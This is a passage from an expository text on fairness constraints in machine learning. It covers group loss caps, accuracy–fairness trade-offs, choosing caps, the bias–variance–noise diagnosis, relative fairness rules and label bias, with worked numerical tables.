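Allowing a gap of 0.1 between the groups' losses reduced the overall loss by about 7% on the law school data and 2% on Adult. The comparison includes no unconstrained model, so the full increase in overall loss from requiring equal group losses is unknown. For the neural network, it is probably at least 11%, because another method in the comparison had a test loss of 0.824 with a gap of 0.56. Capping every group's loss at the common loss of an equal-loss model can't raise the overall loss by more than requiring equality does.

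Small differences in these results may have little to do with the constraint. On Adult, with a gap of 0.1 allowed, a faster but only approximately optimal algorithm had a test loss of 0.338, compared with 0.344 for the main algorithm. The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as allowing a gap of 0.1 instead of zero. It is hard to attribute a difference of 1 or 2% to a fairness constraint unless the researchers also control for the training method, the penalty on large parameters and the random split.

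*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* reports smaller reductions in accuracy. Its method searches over weights on the group losses to find the model that does best on a chosen fairness measure. If the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, minimizing weighted sums can reach or come arbitrarily close to every Pareto-efficient model, so the search covers the same models that capped training can return. On real datasets with several groups, the method improved the chosen fairness measure over other Pareto-efficient methods without reducing test accuracy or, in regression, raising prediction error. Those other methods include minimax training, which itself reduces overall accuracy, so the result does not establish that the method is as accurate as unconstrained training.

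### Fixing the accuracy first

A developer can instead decide how much overall accuracy to give up, then look for the best outcome for the groups within that limit. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) develops this approach for organisations that already use a model. A bank, for example, may find it easier to name a tolerable default rate than an acceptable difference in credit scores between groups.

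The method takes the average loss of the existing model and adds a tolerance δ, such as 1%. Every model whose overall loss is within this limit belongs to the "set of good models". Applied to group losses, the problem becomes

minimise over f in F: the highest group loss,
subject to overall loss ≤ (1 + δ) × loss of the existing model.

With the unconstrained model as the starting point, the two-group example gives these results:

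| Tolerance δ | Constant c | Loss of group B | Reduction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.1224 | – |
| 1% | 0.401 | 0.1092 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.428 | 0.0941 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.448 | 0.0837 | 32% |

The first 1% of tolerance in overall loss lowers group B's loss the most, for the same reason that the first reduction in a cap barely raises overall loss. The model in each row is also the solution for some cap. For instance, a tolerance of 10% gives the same model as a cap of 0.0837. Where the multiplier is 0.28, tightening the cap by a small amount raises overall loss by 0.28 times that amount. Conversely, raising the limit on overall loss by a small amount lowers group B's loss by the reciprocal, about 3.6 times that amount.

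Coston and colleagues train with an exponentiated-gradient algorithm much like the one for caps, but with a multiplier on the overall loss. It also produces a randomised predictor, which a linear program reduces to a mixture of at most two models, and its guarantee has the same form. The method needs only the existing model's average loss, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing individual predictions.

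Their supplement adapts the method to bounded group loss, but the main experiments minimise differences in average predictions. One of them audits COMPAS, which is both a commercial risk score and the name of the dataset built around it. The researchers considered logistic regressions that use only age and the number of prior offences, with a training loss within 1% of the commercial score's. They then found the smallest and largest difference between the average predictions for Black and white defendants:

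| Defendants compared | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Commercial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

Models with nearly the same overall loss differed widely in their disparity between the two groups, and the commercial score had a larger disparity than any of them. Coston and colleagues argue that this matters in US discrimination law, where a company may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is a business necessity. That is hard to show if an equally accurate alternative has a smaller disparity. But no model within the 1% limit eliminated the disparity between people in the two groups who had the same outcome, so eliminating it would probably require giving up more accuracy.

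The results concern average predictions, so they do not show how far a group's loss could fall within the same 1% limit on overall loss. The choice of benchmark also matters, because if the existing model is not the best available, a limit 1% above its loss is more than 1% above the best model's loss. In that case, the developer may instead be able to reduce both the overall loss and the disparity.

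A second experiment used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and defaults could be observed only on those loans. The researchers predicted outcomes for the other applicants from similar funded loans and trained on the completed data. So they could check the results, they simulated the funding decisions and defaults with models fitted to the real data. Their method reduced the difference in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged and other regions, while ranking applicants by risk about as well as the benchmark models. Evaluating the models on funded loans alone made the disparities look smaller than they were.

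Capped training has the same problem when a lender calculates group losses from funded loans. Those losses measure how well the model predicts for people the lender already accepts, so the cap may not hold across all of a group's applicants. Filling in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants helps only if they would default at the same rate as funded applicants with the same recorded features, which the lender cannot verify from its own records.

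## Choosing the cap, and what a group average hides

A trade-off curve shows how much overall accuracy is lost at each cap, but not how much error a group should have to accept, which depends on what an error does to people. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two uses of facial recognition. When police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. When a government checks that people comply with visa rules, a missed match can make someone look non-compliant and may lead to deportation. A strict cap on false positives addresses the main harm in the first case but not in the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard how much error to accept as a moral decision that people should make for each use, not one to settle by mathematical convenience.

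It is safer to pick a provisional cap before seeing what the models achieve, because it is easy to accept whatever loss they reach. One benchmark is the prediction loss of the process that the model will replace, measured separately for each group. Setting each group's cap at that level ensures that no group gets worse predictions than before.

### The useful range

Diana and colleagues find the range of caps worth considering with a single run of MinimaxFair, their minimax algorithm. The algorithm starts by weighting each group by its share of the population, so its first model is the unconstrained one. That model's highest group loss is the top of the range. The bottom is the minimax value, which the highest group loss of the final mixture approximates. In the original two-group example, the range runs from 0.06 to 0.1224.

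Within this range, the developer can train models at several caps around the provisional one and check whether a slightly stricter cap would greatly reduce overall accuracy. Diana and colleagues call the top of the range the largest cap anyone would want to accept. That seems too strong, because the unconstrained model may already be accurate enough for every group, and a looser cap is then still useful as an alarm threshold after deployment.

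With separate caps there is no single range, because lowering one group's cap raises the lowest feasible cap for another. If group A's cap is 0.03, the constant can't exceed 0.4, and the lowest feasible cap for group B rises to 0.11. Both ends of the range are estimates, so the developer should recompute them on data not used in training.

### What an infeasible cap reveals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend more data or better features for a group that cannot meet its cap. To decide between them, a developer can use a decomposition from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* It splits a group's expected loss into three parts:

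expected loss of group a = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the loss that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features and the group attribute. Bias and variance both depend on the average prediction of the same kind of model trained on many different samples. Bias is the loss from the distance between this average and the best possible prediction. Variance is the loss from the scatter of the individual models' predictions around the average. For squared error, the three parts add up to the total loss. For 0-1 error, a majority vote replaces the average, and variance lowers the error for people whom the majority gets wrong, because some individual models may get them right.

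In the two-group example, a group's loss is 0.02 + (c − m)², where 0.02 is noise and the rest is bias. If a developer estimates the unconstrained constant from 100 people, variance adds about 0.0005. Group B's expected loss is then about 0.123, and even unlimited data would lower it by less than 1%.

| What the developer observes | Main cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the cap in training but not on new people, and the loss on new people keeps falling as the training set grows | Variance | More examples from the group |
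| A more flexible model lowers the group's loss on new people | Bias | A richer model class |
| Each group could meet its cap with its own model, but no shared model meets every cap | Bias from sharing one model | Features that separate the groups' patterns, or looser caps |
| Neither more data nor richer models lower the loss | Noise | New kinds of measurement |

When no model can meet the cap on the training data, variance is usually not the cause. Training is already a search for the model that best fits those examples, and the best achievable fit tends to get worse as examples are added. More data can still help indirectly, by letting the developer use a richer model class without overfitting.

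To estimate the value of more data, Chen and colleagues train on subsamples of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's loss on new people:

loss of group a ≈ α × n_a^−β + δ,

where n_a is the number of training examples from the group and δ is the level that the curve approaches. If δ is above the cap, more data of the same kind will never be enough. Otherwise the group needs about (α / (ζ − δ))^(1/β) examples. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.08, a cap of 0.10 takes 2,500 examples and a cap of 0.09 takes 10,000. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate, because the shrinking part of the curve dominates at practical sample sizes.

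They applied the method to the Adult income data, using random forests without gender as a feature. Raising the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and the fitted curves predict that a gap of about eight percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. When they predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The curves for that task suggest that sampling more reviews of the under-represented gender could eliminate the gap.

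Noise is much harder to measure. A nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error rate on the income data at 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. If that is right, no model using these features could meet a common cap of 8%. But a second method put the rate for men between 0.1 and 4%. The two ranges for men don't overlap, so at least one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge without assumptions about the data. Comparing two models is easier, because noise is the same for both and cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

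When noise seems to be the cause, the next step is to find out which people the features describe badly. Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people in which the groups' error rates differ most. Among executives and managers, the income model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54% and 46%. The gap may be wider among managers because the recorded features explain their pay better for men. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs might help.

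Sometimes nothing can bring a group's error under the cap. If a patient's survival depends on an infection caught next week, no measurement taken today can remove that uncertainty. The developer then has to accept a looser cap or decide not to use the model for that purpose. Agarwal and colleagues note that in some contexts the best intervention may be to avoid a technological one.

### Groups of unequal difficulty

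A common cap does not adjust for how predictable each group is. In the variant of the two-group example with noisier labels in group B, the lowest loss that any constant prediction can give is 0.02 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The constant 0.7 meets a common cap of 0.20. Group B's loss is then equal to the cap and as low as it can be, while group A's loss of 0.18 satisfies the cap even though it is nine times that group's minimum.

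Such differences are common, at least for simple models. Han and colleagues predicted the income of full-time workers in all 50 US states from one feature at a time, such as age or education, and divided workers by sex or by race. In each of the 400 combinations, they measured how much the best linear model for each group improves on predicting the mean. One group's improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of cases, and the two were within a factor of 1.25 in only 27%. Models with many features might show smaller or larger differences.

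One alternative is to cap the excess loss, also called regret. Let L*_a be the lowest loss that any model in the class could give group a if it served only that group. The rule is

loss of group a − L*_a ≤ r for every group a.

Minimax regret makes r as small as possible. The other alternative uses the ratio from Han and colleagues and requires every group to receive at least a share ρ of its possible improvement over a baseline. Maximin relative improvement makes ρ as large as possible. If L0_a is the baseline's loss on group a, the two rules become

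ζ_a = L*_a + r and ζ_a = (1 − ρ) × L0_a + ρ × L*_a.

Both rules are thus ways of setting separate caps, and the existing algorithms can enforce them once the developer has estimated L*_a and chosen r or ρ. In the noisier variant they give these results:

| Rule | Constant c | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Excess, A | Excess, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.38 | 0.0264 | 0.3024 | 0.0064 | 0.1024 |
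| Minimax | 0.70 | 0.1800 | 0.2000 | 0.1600 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.0600 | 0.2400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Maximin relative improvement (baseline: always predict 0) | 0.42 | 0.0344 | 0.2784 | 0.0144 | 0.0784 |

Han and colleagues justify their rule by treating the groups as negotiators who get the baseline if they fail to agree. For two groups, it is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. No other available model could lower one group's loss without raising the other's. The rule treats the groups symmetrically. Rescaling one group's losses, or adding a fixed amount to them, doesn't change the solution. And a richer model class can't hurt a group if the other group's lowest achievable loss stays the same. The rule also never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is in the model class. Minimax regret can leave a group worse off, as it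 did white workers in the North Dakota example.

The rule's weak point is that its result depends on the baseline. In the table, the baseline is always predicting 0, and the rule selects 0.42, which gives both groups 84% of their possible improvement. If the baseline is always predicting 1, the rule selects 0.58. If it is the overall mean, 0.38, the rule selects the mean itself, and neither group gains anything. Han and colleagues recommend the mean as the default for regression, but they also warn against a baseline that is already a compromise between the groups, which the mean is in a model without features. They reply that a different baseline defines a different problem, and that the conventions of the field should usually determine the choice. A developer without such a convention can still pick the baseline that gives the answer they prefer.

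Estimation is harder too, because the developer must learn L*_a from the same limited data. The convergence guarantee of Han and colleagues divides the sampling error by the smallest potential improvement of any group. If a group's loss could fall by only 0.01, an error of 0.002 in measuring it shifts the ratio by about 0.2.

A more serious objection to both relative rules is that L*_a depends on which features the developer chose to record. If these describe a group badly, its lowest achievable loss is high, so its cap loosens and a nearly useless model can pass. An absolute cap would be infeasible in that case, which would prompt the developer to look for better features. A developer can combine the absolute and relative caps by giving each group the smaller of ζ and L*_a + r. In the variant, ζ = 0.24 and r = 0.04 give caps of 0.06 for group A and 0.24 for group B, and only the constant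 0.5 meets both.

### Enough for the group but not for its members

A cap resembles a sufficiency standard in moral philosophy, which holds that justice requires everyone to have enough and that inequality above that level doesn't matter in itself. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the view with ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but an unequal division can save eight. A cap similarly requires adequate accuracy for every group and allows any differences that remain when overall loss is minimized within that limit.

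But sufficientarianism is usually about individuals, and a cap applies to group averages. Hertweck and colleagues describe a group in which 95% of members fall just short of the threshold and 5% are far above it, so the group's average meets the threshold. In another group, 95% are just above the threshold and 5% are far below it, so the average falls short. If the threshold is what people need to survive, judging by averages would identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

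The same can happen with losses. Take two groups of 100 people and a cap of 0.10, and suppose that a loss of up to 0.10 is good enough for any one person:

| Group | Individual losses | Average | Members above 0.10 | Meets the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 people at 0.11, 10 at 0 | 0.099 | 90% | Yes |
| Q | 95 people at 0.06, 5 at 0.95 | 0.1045 | 5% | No |

The objection is weaker for losses than for benefits, because a loss can't fall below zero, so a few members with low losses can offset only so much. If a group meets its cap, at most half its members can have a loss of twice the cap or more, and at most a tenth can have a loss of ten times the cap or more. If 90% of such a group's members exceed the cap, as in group P, fewer than 10% can have a loss of twice the cap or more. With 0-1 error the problem disappears, since the average is the share of people the model gets wrong.

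Whether group P has a complaint depends on how harm grows with the loss. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a pill that cures, where half a pill does nothing. If harm jumps in the same way once the loss passes 0.10, the model fails 90% of group P. If harm grows smoothly, a loss of 0.11 is hardly worse than 0.10, and group Q's five very bad predictions deserve the weight they get in the average.

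For a real cliff, the developer can cap the share of each group that falls over it:

P[loss > t | A = a] ≤ q for every group a.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest a requirement of this form, for example that at least 90% of every group reach the threshold. With t = 0.10 and q = 0.10, group P fails and group Q passes. The requirement in effect caps a quantile of each group's losses. It is still bounded group loss, with a new loss that equals 1 when the original loss is above t and 0 otherwise, so it is as hard to train for as classification error. A test on fresh data works as before.

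A developer worried about the worst-served members can cap the average loss of the worst 5% in each group. Hertweck and colleagues propose the equivalent for benefits. The average for the worst 5% is 0.11 in group P and 0.95 in group Q, so this rule favours P, whereas the quantile rule favours Q. It also keeps training convex when the original loss is convex. However, the rule needs more data, because the average uses only 50 of every 1,000 test examples.

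Finer groups help when the badly served people share a recorded trait. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients in five ethnic groups. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30% across the ethnic groups, and among cardiac patients from 5 to 20%. A cap on each ethnic group as a whole could miss these differences, so a developer could also cap error for each combination of ethnicity and illness. A group's high error rate in one sample may be partly due to chance, so the developer would need new data to confirm it. Finer groups would not help group P if its 90 people shared no recorded trait.

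### Labels that record past bias

All these measures compare predictions with recorded labels. Suppose the labels in the original two-group example are risk ratings, and the records overstate the risk of everyone in group B by 0.3. The group's recorded mean is 0.7, but its true mean is 0.4.

| Cap | Constant c | Measured loss of group B | True loss of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.1224 | 0.0204 |
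| 0.0825 | 0.45 | 0.0825 | 0.0225 |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0600 | 0.0300 |

The strictest cap halves the measured loss but raises the true loss by almost half, because it moves a nearly correct prediction for group B towards the biased records. A better feature that lets the model tell the groups apart raises the true loss further. The model then predicts 0.7 for group B, which lowers the measured loss to 0.02 and raises the true loss to 0.11.

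In general, if the records are off by b for everyone in a group and the predictions match the records on average, then under squared error

true loss = measured loss + b².

No cap on the measured loss can reduce the b² term. Splitting the loss into noise, bias and variance doesn't reveal the term, because a consistent prejudice in the labels is easy to predict and looks like low noise. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis.

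Random recording errors have the opposite effect. They add variance to a group's measured loss whatever the model predicts, so a cap can look infeasible simply because the group's records were kept carelessly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would limit measures based on errors to cases where people agree on the true outcome, such as cancer screening. They consider selection rates more suitable for hiring, lending and access to education, where past decisions may be prejudiced and people don't agree on the true outcome. A minimum selection rate for every group doesn't use the labels, but it therefore doesn't measure whether the model selects the right people within a group.

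A better label solves more of the problem when one is available. A lender can use repayment instead of past approvals, although it observes repayment only for the loans it made. If the label is a human judgement, independent assessors can re-rate a random sample from each group without knowing anyone's group. The average difference between their ratings and the recorded labels estimates b for each group, provided the assessors don't share the original bias.
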